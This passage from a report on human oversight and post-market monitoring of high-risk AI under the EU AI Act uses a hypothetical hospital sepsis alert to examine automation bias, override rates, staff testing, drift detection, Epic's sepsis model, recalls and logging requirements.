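The medical evidence bears more directly on the sepsis alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions but not how often they are misled in practice.

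A missing warning can mislead too. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors, but the result should still worry the sepsis company, because its nurses face a missing warning four times a month.

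Training is the usual remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In one study, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received advice from a language model on six written cases. For half the doctors, the advice contained serious errors in three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The study had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations do not reliably help either and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

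In one experiment, wrong advice did similar damage when the researchers attributed it to a human expert. A second human reviewer may therefore offer no protection if they see the first reviewer's opinion before making their own judgment.

#### Loss of skill

Oversight also depends on staff keeping the skills to work without the system. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

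A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. The 36.3% figure is uncertain because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

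The Norwegian result makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but a hospital can find out whether its own staff have lost skill by switching the AI off for some sessions and measuring their performance.

#### Where people improved on the machine

People sometimes correct a machine well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate see a computer-generated risk score. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. Green cites this case as evidence against his own general conclusion.

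In a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice noted that officers who individually reviewed the people flagged by automated checks had rejected at least five in every six as false matches.

Human review can also make results worse. In a trial with GPT-4, now an old model, the model alone scored 92% on difficult written cases, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%.

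A plausible explanation is that people catch errors when they have their own information and can easily check the output. The Allegheny staff knew things about the family that were not in the score. Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI helps doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested it. If this is right, the nurses may also be able to catch errors, because they can go and look at the patient.

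### What timing data can reveal

A signature can be weak evidence that a person reviewed a decision. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

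Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that rate. Cigna's own dashboards listed four minutes for deciding a request for advance approval, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some of the doctors complained that four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 121,000 denials would have taken more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

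Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued in California over the reviews. The software was a simple matching program more than a decade old, but the same pattern could arise with any system whose outputs need human sign-off, including AI agents that ask a person to approve their actions.

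A design review would have found little wrong, since qualified doctors had the authority to decide and signed every denial. The problem showed in the timing data, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. An auditor can use the same method elsewhere by timing a few careful reviewers to estimate the shortest plausible review, then counting how many real reviews were faster. She should look at individual cases as well as the average, and check whether approvals arrive in bursts. This requires logs that record each reviewer's actions.

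Review times are useful only for detecting nominal reviews. A two-second review is almost certainly nominal, but a ten-minute review may mean that the reviewer opened the file and did something else. Once staff know that the auditor checks times, some will also leave files open for longer.

### Why the override rate misleads

Organisations can also report the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change or reject. Software can calculate it automatically, and a rate above zero seems to show that reviewers are thinking for themselves.

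Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An auditor who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Here are three very different situations in which reviewers override 2% of 1,000 outputs:

| Situation | Errors by the system | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs wrongly changed |
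|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 |
| Accurate system, reviewers who change the wrong cases | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The seventh hospital's nurses receive about 114 warnings a month, of which 98 are false. If they dismiss 98 warnings, their override rate is 86%, whether they dismissed only the false ones or all 16 real ones and 82 false ones.

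The auditor can tell these situations apart by having independent experts examine a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. In the second row of the table, 180 of the 980 accepted outputs are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about 18 errors. In the first row, it would contain none. A sample of the overrides would then identify the reviewers in the third row. Both checks require someone to know the right answer. The hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

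Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a possible safety indicator but stresses that they still need validation. They are probably most useful for prompting questions. If the rate falls from 6% to 1% in the month after a hospital cuts its staff, somebody should find out why. Setting a minimum rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by changing outputs at random.

### Testing staff with known errors

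The direct way to measure *d* is to give staff cases the system got wrong and count how many they catch. The first decision is which errors to use. At the seventh hospital, false alarms outnumber missed cases by 98 to 4. A random sample of 100 errors would contain about 96 false alarms, and nurses could score 96% without catching any missed cases of sepsis, so the hospital needs a separate test for those.

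That test needs 100 past admissions in which the patient had sepsis and the alert gave no warning before treatment. The company's trial on 10,000 admissions produced only 40 (28 that the alert missed and 12 that it flagged late), and the seventh hospital would need about two years to collect 100 alone. The company will have to gather them from several hospitals, which also makes it unlikely that a nurse recognises a former patient.

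Each nurse sees the patient's record unfold hour by hour on the usual screen, with the alert behaving as it did at the time, and decides whether to call a doctor. The organisers count a case as caught if she calls before the original staff began treatment. They mix the 100 cases with several hundred that the alert got right, because otherwise the nurses would soon learn that the patient has sepsis whenever the alert stays silent. The organisers also use the added cases to estimate *f*.

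Suppose staff catch 62 of the 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%. It would be wider if only ten nurses judged ten cases each, because one tired nurse could affect a tenth of the results.

If nurses also act on every correct warning, the alert and the nurses together find 80% of cases plus 62% of the remaining 20%, or about 92%. If they act on only nine in ten correct warnings, the total falls to about 84%. The hospital should therefore also measure how nurses respond to correct warnings.

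To find out whether the alert has made nurses less watchful, the hospital needs to compare the 62 catches with those of a second group of nurses who judge the same 100 cases with no alert on the screen. If the second group catches 75, the first group apparently missed 13 more cases because the alert stayed silent. With only 100 cases, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 26, so the hospital would want more cases before drawing a firm conclusion.

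#### Realism, awareness and workload

Testing nurses on replayed records may understate what they would catch on the ward, where experienced nurses also notice when a patient looks grey or has become confused. Other features of the test push the result upwards. The nurse sits in a quiet room with one record at a time. She also sees far more missed cases in an afternoon than she would in a year of ordinary work, and people generally watch less closely for rare events. Simulated wards with actors would be more realistic, but running 100 cases that way would be expensive.

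Staff usually try harder when they know they are being tested. Airport security partly avoids this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during normal shifts and tells the screener afterwards. An employer could similarly put fictitious applicants into a recruiter's queue at little risk to anyone. But on a hospital ward, a fictitious emergency might draw a nurse away from a real one, and nobody could justify suppressing a correct warning about a real patient to see whether staff notice. Unannounced tests in hospitals are therefore best kept to work that can wait, such as reviewing closed cases.

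Workload affects the result at least as much. Green points out that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A score from nurses with six patients each is weak evidence of how nurses with twelve would perform. The test should reproduce the normal caseload, including false alarms, and the hospital should repeat it after any large change in staffing.

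Staff should know in advance that such tests happen, even if they do not know when. If managers use individual scores for discipline, nurses will protect themselves by calling a doctor about every patient. It is usually better to give each nurse their own score privately and report only group results.

Even if the test is well designed, it covers only errors that somebody has already discovered. If doctors never diagnosed a patient's sepsis, that patient cannot be one of the 100 cases.

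Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argued that the AI Act should make tests of oversight compulsory. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Article 14 as adopted does not expressly require such a test, but it does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A notified body could reasonably ask the sepsis company how it knows that they can.

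### Individual oversight or institutional review

Green would stop relying on individual overseers as the main safeguard. Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Joint Research Centre's experiment to policymakers, similarly calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system, with clear guidance on when to override the AI and regular monitoring of outcomes.

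Institutions can detect problems that no individual can. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from the software company Epic before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Each doctor saw one patient at a time and had no way to notice the pattern. Individual oversight also lets a company whose software fails blame the nurse who should have caught the mistake.

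There are still good reasons to keep individual overseers. In their article on human oversight and fairness, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) identify two in the academic literature: people can reduce errors and bias, and assigning oversight to a named person makes someone accountable. In the case on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice treated individual human review as a condition for acting on an automated match. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit applications. Individual overseers can also respond to urgent cases, such as a patient who deteriorates overnight, when a committee that meets monthly cannot.

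Green's argument is more persuasive about approving the alert than about using it on the ward. Nurses should keep checking the alert, but the company should not get credit for their checks without evidence that they work. If neither the company nor the hospital has tested how often staff catch the alert's errors, an assessor could assume they catch none (*d* = 0) and ask whether the alert is still acceptable when all four missed patients a month go unnoticed. If it isn't, the company would have a reason to run the test.

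## Monitoring the system in use

No individual nurse would notice if the sepsis alert slowly got worse. Somebody has to add up the results over months and compare them with results from before the sale. In post-market monitoring, the provider collects and analyses such data according to a plan.

Evidence gathered before the sale goes out of date because it describes the patients and treatment of that time, before nurses had the alert. Since the company ran its test, the seventh hospital may have opened a cancer ward, bought new blood analysers or begun giving antibiotics earlier. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of drift: "covariate shift", in which the mix of patients changes, and "concept drift", in which the same readings come to mean something different.

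The pandemic brought a sudden change of this sort. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model because nurses were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations, which a count of alerts can't distinguish. The model may have performed poorly on the new mix of patients, or the alerts may have been accurate but too many for an overstretched staff to handle.

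### What the Act requires after release

The European Commission's *Article 72* gives the current text of the provider's duty. The company must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the alert's performance throughout its life, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation must include a written plan for this monitoring, so the notified body can read it before the alert is sold. The company may build all this into the monitoring that device law already requires, if the protection is equivalent.

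The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The older wording, also shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72*, called for a binding template and a list of required elements by February 2026. Makers of hiring tools will have three months to use the guidance before their requirements apply.

The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records that Articles 72 and 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as medical devices. On that reading, providers must already monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. But the Commission's proposal also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to monitor yet. This uncertainty does not affect the sepsis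 company, because it starts selling after August 2028.

The hospital's own duty under Article 26 is to monitor the alert "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the company largely decides what the hospital must do. If the instructions only advise staff to "monitor performance regularly", the duty requires very little. Many deployers don't realise they have this duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare, lists "That is the vendor's job" among the common misconceptions. Banks and other financial institutions meet the duty by following the governance rules already set by financial services law.

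### Writing the plan

Suppose the company improved its alert after the failed test. The new version catches 90% of sepsis cases before treatment and still gives a false alarm for 10% of other patients. The company keeps 80% as the lowest acceptable detection rate. At the seventh hospital, nurses can expect 18 useful warnings, 98 false alarms and two missed cases a month. The core of a monitoring plan could look like this:

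| What to measure | For which patients | Trigger | How often | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: share of patients with blood results less than 24 hours old | Each ward | Below 75%, against 80% at the start | Weekly | The hospital's data manager |
| Outputs: number of warnings | The whole hospital, then each ward | Fewer than 86 or more than 146 a month | Monthly | The senior sepsis nurse, who informs the company |
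| Outcomes: cases caught before treatment | Everyone, then by age, sex and, where lawful, ethnic group | 12 missed out of 69 | After every 69 cases | The company's head of clinical safety |
| Harm: death or serious deterioration after a missing or late warning | Every patient | One case | Same day | Safety officers at the hospital and the company |

The warning limits are about three standard deviations above and below the expected 116. An unchanged alert would cross them in about three months out of 1,000, so a crossing justifies a phone call.

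An auditor can judge the plan's design by reading it. To see how it worked in practice, she should ask when a measure last crossed its trigger, who responded and how soon. If the company reports that no measure ever has, she can recalculate the measures from the raw data.

The plan also needs a rule for withdrawing the alert. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes decommissioning in what a monitoring plan covers. For the sepsis alert, one natural limit is the performance of the nurses' old checklist, which caught about 65% of cases. An alert that misses 24 of 69 cases catches about the same share as the checklist did, and it produces 98 false alarms a month.

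The choice is harder between 65% and 80%, where the alert no longer meets the company's own criterion. Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think does not comply, but patients may be safer with a 75% alert than with none while the company works on a correction. The company and the hospital should settle this in advance, because afterwards the company will have an interest in protecting the sale. They should also decide what nurses will do when somebody switches the alert off, since a nurse who joined two years ago may never have used the checklist.

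### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The hospital can count inputs and outputs the same day, but it learns the outcomes only when doctors have settled the diagnoses. For this reason, many organisations watch mainly the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. It compares the share of cases in each category now (*a*) with the share in a reference period (*e*), and adds up the result over all categories:

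PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Suppose half the patients in the company's test were under 70 and half were older, and at the seventh hospital the split is now 60/40. Then:

PSI = (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. These limits are conventions with no link to patient harm, and they ignore the number of patients. Among 1,000 admissions, a shift from a 50/50 split to 60/40 is almost certainly real, although it counts as little change under the rule. On a ward with 100 patients and ten categories, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

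Input drift does not necessarily cause harm. If the alert works equally well at all ages, the change from 50/50 to 60/40 makes no difference to anyone.

The alert can also get worse with almost no change in its inputs or in the number of warnings. Suppose 120 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly patients have a fever, including nearly all of the 20 with sepsis. Then ten of those 20 start taking drugs that suppress fever. The share of patients with a fever falls from 12% to 11%, for a PSI of about 0.001, which is too small to prompt an investigation. If the alert now misses half of those ten patients, its detection rate drops from 90% to 70%, but the number of warnings falls only from 116 to 112, well inside the limits in the plan. Both measures barely change because sepsis patients are such a small share of the total.

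Input and output measures are still useful because they are easy to collect and quickly show when a data feed is broken. But to find out whether the alert still catches sepsis, the hospital has to count the sepsis cases the alert caught and those it missed.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity, falls from 90% to 80%. The company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm about an alert that hasn't changed, and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of sepsis cases it needs is:

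*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

At 2% of admissions, 69 cases take about 3,450 admissions, or three and a half months. The plan's trigger of 12 missed cases follows from this. An unchanged alert would miss 12 or more about 4% of the time, while one that had fallen to 80% would do so about 75% of the time. (That is slightly below the intended 80% because the formula is an approximation and cases come in whole numbers.)

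During those months, the weakened alert would miss about 14 patients instead of seven. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

For smaller groups, the wait can be impractically long. If one in ten sepsis patients belongs to a particular ethnic group, the seventh hospital needs nearly three years to collect 69 cases from that group. Twenty hospitals of the same size would need less than two months, or about five days to collect 69 cases across all patients. The company should therefore pool the data, but it should also keep the figures for each hospital, since the average can look good even if the alert has stopped working at one of them.

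#### Patients who got no warning

A fall in the alert's detection rate is hard to see if the hospital checks only the flagged patients, whom it already has on a list. If the alert detects 90% of sepsis cases, 18 of 116 flagged patients have sepsis, or 15.5%. If it detects 80%, 16 of 114 do, or 14%. Nobody would notice that difference in a month's figures, though the number of missed sepsis cases has doubled from two to four.

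So somebody must also look for sepsis among the nearly 900 patients without a warning. A random sample of 100 would contain, on average, less than one of the four missed cases. A more efficient method is to review every patient in this group who had a blood culture and antibiotics, moved to intensive care, or died. If that comes to 60 patients a month at 15 minutes each, a doctor needs 15 hours a month. This method can't find a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected.

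#### Treatment that blurs the outcome

Once nurses act on the alert, their response affects the data that the company uses to judge it. A nurse gets a warning and calls a doctor, who orders a blood culture and antibiotics to be safe. Many studies define sepsis partly by those two orders, so the patient may count as a case and the warning as correct. The opposite error can occur when early treatment stops an infection before the patient meets the definition, because the warning then counts as a false alarm even though the alert helped.

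*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments, acknowledges that it has this problem, because the alert was live throughout. Having doctors review the notes without seeing the warnings can reduce the first error. To address the second, the hospital would need comparable patients whose nurses got no warning. It could run the alert silently for a few weeks before switching it on, but randomly withholding warnings later would be hard to justify if staff believe the warnings save lives.

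### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows how long a weak system can stay in use. The company released it in 2018, and the independent study that found it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases appeared in 2021. In that study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan also found that the model had flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, when Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. (The AUROC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.)

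Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

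The results also varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare could use 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Even with a suitable threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and following this advice excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the study. If a company left such patients out of its monitoring, the system would appear to perform better than it does.

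Performance results depend heavily on the unit of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another evaluation of the new version, reports a score of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions. When each prediction was judged separately, the model produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both scores are correct, but a nurse's experience is probably closer to the second. A monitoring plan should specify the unit before anyone sees the results.

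Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so they could not fully avoid the blurring of outcomes. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which is some evidence that the new alerts had not altered who counted as a case. Every site had tuned the model, so the study did not test how it performs untuned.

The pattern extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models did worse in outside studies than in the company's own figures, and that their performance varied a good deal between sites.

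### Incident reports and recalls

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident, or probably did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days from the day the provider learns of the incident, ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in ways that could spoil a later inquiry into the cause.

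A hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the company immediately, and then the authorities. If it can't reach the company, Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies the reporting rules of Article 73 to the hospital instead. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights. If a patient dies after the system fails to raise an alert, the company reports the death under device law, which has similar time limits. Unlawful discrimination, such as missing sepsis more often in one ethnic group, could fall under Article 73, but someone would first have to find the pattern in the outcome data, because no single event would reveal it.

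US experience suggests that incident reports are a poor substitute for such data. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports in the FDA's database to 823 AI devices for the years 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Manufacturers sometimes asked the user for more information and got no answer. The database classed two events as deaths, but neither report attributed the death to the device.

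The FDA's form lists three types of event: malfunction, injury and death. An alert with a 90% detection rate will miss one sepsis patient in ten even when it works as the company promised, so no single miss proves a malfunction. Babic and colleagues point out that the usual categories are also poorly suited to reporting drift or poor performance in one group.

Studies of recalls give a rough idea of how often problems lead to action:

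| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Link with clinical evidence | Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall | 7.8% recalled without a clinical performance study, 2.6% with one |

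In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recall events, with some devices recalled more than once. The share of recalls in the first year was about double that for all devices cleared by the same route, which lets a maker show that its product is equivalent to an existing one. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

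Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also searched American adverse-event reports and European safety notices. Among recalled devices, the most common problems were with how people used the device, though the link with recall was statistically uncertain. More worryingly, their tables show that 22 of the 43 recalled devices matched no report or notice in either source. Some of these may be failures to match product names, but a regulator who relied on the reports could have had no warning of about half the recalls.

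Low numbers are therefore hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice than a broken hip implant, because a patient whose cancer the software missed may never learn that software was involved.

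The FDA seems to recognise the gap. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics and data sources to use and what should trigger a closer look. The request imposed no duties. Pharmaphorum reports that in 2026 the agency's device centre also asked for views on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release.

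### Updating a system already on the market

When monitoring shows a decline, the company will usually want to retrain the alert, but the retrained alert is a different product from the one the notified body examined.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the sepsis company could propose to retrain the alert once a year on new admissions, with the same inputs, and to release the new version only if its detection rate on fresh patients is still at least 80%. It could not use the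 plan to extend the alert to children, because the device must keep its intended use.

The AI Act achieves a similar result through its definition of "substantial modification". According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. The recital exempts changes that occur as a system keeps learning in use, if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the assessment.

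The sepsis alert does not learn by itself, but planned retraining should also fall outside the definition, because the company foresaw it. CERRE takes this view of updates made under a "pre-declared change control plan". The important difference between products is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before authorising the device, and a notified body can do much the same for the sepsis alert. The maker of a hiring tool assesses its own product, so it also approves its own list of future changes. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that first assessment. They will be tempted to include nearly every change they might later make.

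Some changes are hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This leaves the code and training data unchanged but may change the risks. The same is true when a hospital raises the alert's threshold to reduce false alarms.

In another example, a hospital uses several AI systems in sequence. One estimates patients' risk before surgery. Another monitors them on the ward afterwards and applies looser alarm limits to those the first system rated low-risk. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives ratings that mean something slightly different, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions "where relevant", but the maker of the ward system may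 not know about the update, and only the hospital can see both systems.

### Who pays, and who has the data

The Act makes the company responsible for monitoring, but the patients' records are at the hospital. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires the hospital to inform the company only "where relevant". Neither clearly entitles the company to the 15 hours of a doctor's time each month that the outcome count requires. At €100 an hour, that time costs €18,000 a year for one alert at one hospital, and a large hospital may have dozens of AI systems. If the contract doesn't cover this work, probably nobody will do it.

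Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. The company has its own reason not to push for these checks, since a decline in accuracy that it hasn't measured costs it nothing this year.

Privacy law is also an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than companies suggest. In the study of Epic's new version, each health system analysed its own records and the researchers pooled only the results, so no patient data passed between sites. The sepsis company could do the same by giving every customer a program that counts sepsis cases, and how many the system caught and missed, by age and sex, and returns only the totals. The company would have to suppress very small numbers, which might identify someone, and rely on each hospital's diagnoses, though an auditor could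 check a sample of those at the hospital.

Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold all sensitive operational data. A company that sells them face recognition may therefore know the least about the uses where a mistake could lead to an arrest.

The company should also share data with the hospitals. If the alert starts failing at two hospitals, the seventh would want to know before it has accumulated 69 cases of its own. The Act requires the company to inform deployers when it takes corrective action, but does not expressly require it to share an early suspicion. A hospital that wants to be told of early suspicions should write that into the contract, along with the doctor's 15 hours.

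## Keeping records an investigator can rely on

The sepsis company's monitoring plan requires same-day action after even a single death that follows a missing or late warning. An investigator then has to find out what the software calculated, what the nurse saw and what she did. If nobody recorded these things at the time, the investigator has to rely on people's memories.

### What organisations must log, and for how long

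The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the deployer and post-market monitoring by the provider.

For most systems, the article does not list what to record. appliedAI Institute's *record keeping*, an engineering guide, advises providers to work it out from the risk assessment and the intended purpose. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has minimum fields. The logs must include:

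- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An investigator could use these fields to find out which picture caused a wrongful arrest and who confirmed the match. They are much less useful if the system failed to recognise someone, because the log need only include input data that led to a match. Logging every face would fill that gap, but the police would then be storing pictures of thousands of people they are not looking for. The list also omits the match score, the threshold and the model version.

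Three other articles say how long organisations must keep their records:

| Article | Who keeps what | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | The provider keeps the technical documentation, quality management records, notified body decisions and declaration of conformity | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control | A period appropriate to the intended purpose, and at least six months |
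| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs under its control | The same as under Article 19 |

Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the retention period for logs. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

If a patient's family sues after two years, the company will still have the file describing how the alert works, which it must keep for ten years, but the hospital may have deleted the patient's scores after the required six months. Six months is also too short for some of the monitoring. The seventh hospital needs nearly three years to collect enough sepsis cases from a small ethnic group, so it would have to save those results separately. For a system like this, both organisations should read "appropriate to the intended purpose" as requiring more than the six-month minimum.

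### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards on logging should eventually add detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international specification for logging in AI systems. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on this specification and adds the mapping to the Act on which a presumption of conformity depends.

Neither standard is finished. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft. The consultation on the European standard has since ended. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the catalogue entry and sample text for the European draft, gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date. Publication on that date would leave makers of hiring tools about six months before their deadline, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

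CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that saves time by letting an AI standard skip its final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If it uses this route for logging, companies may have to follow a first edition with known faults.

In the European draft, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition of an "event" also includes an expected change that does not occur. This matters for the sepsis alert, whose most dangerous failure is a warning that never appears.

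CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, describes a log entry as typically containing a timestamp, a source, an event type, data and a severity label. A user's decision to override the system can be an event. The provider would have to justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, explain how accurate the timestamps are, and specify what happens if the log's memory fills up.

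### Reconstructing one missed case

One night in March 2029, a 71-year-old patient on a medical ward at the seventh hospital develops sepsis. The alert gives no warning. A doctor starts antibiotics at 09:40, and the patient dies two days later. Doctors who review the notes conclude that the sepsis had begun by 03:00.

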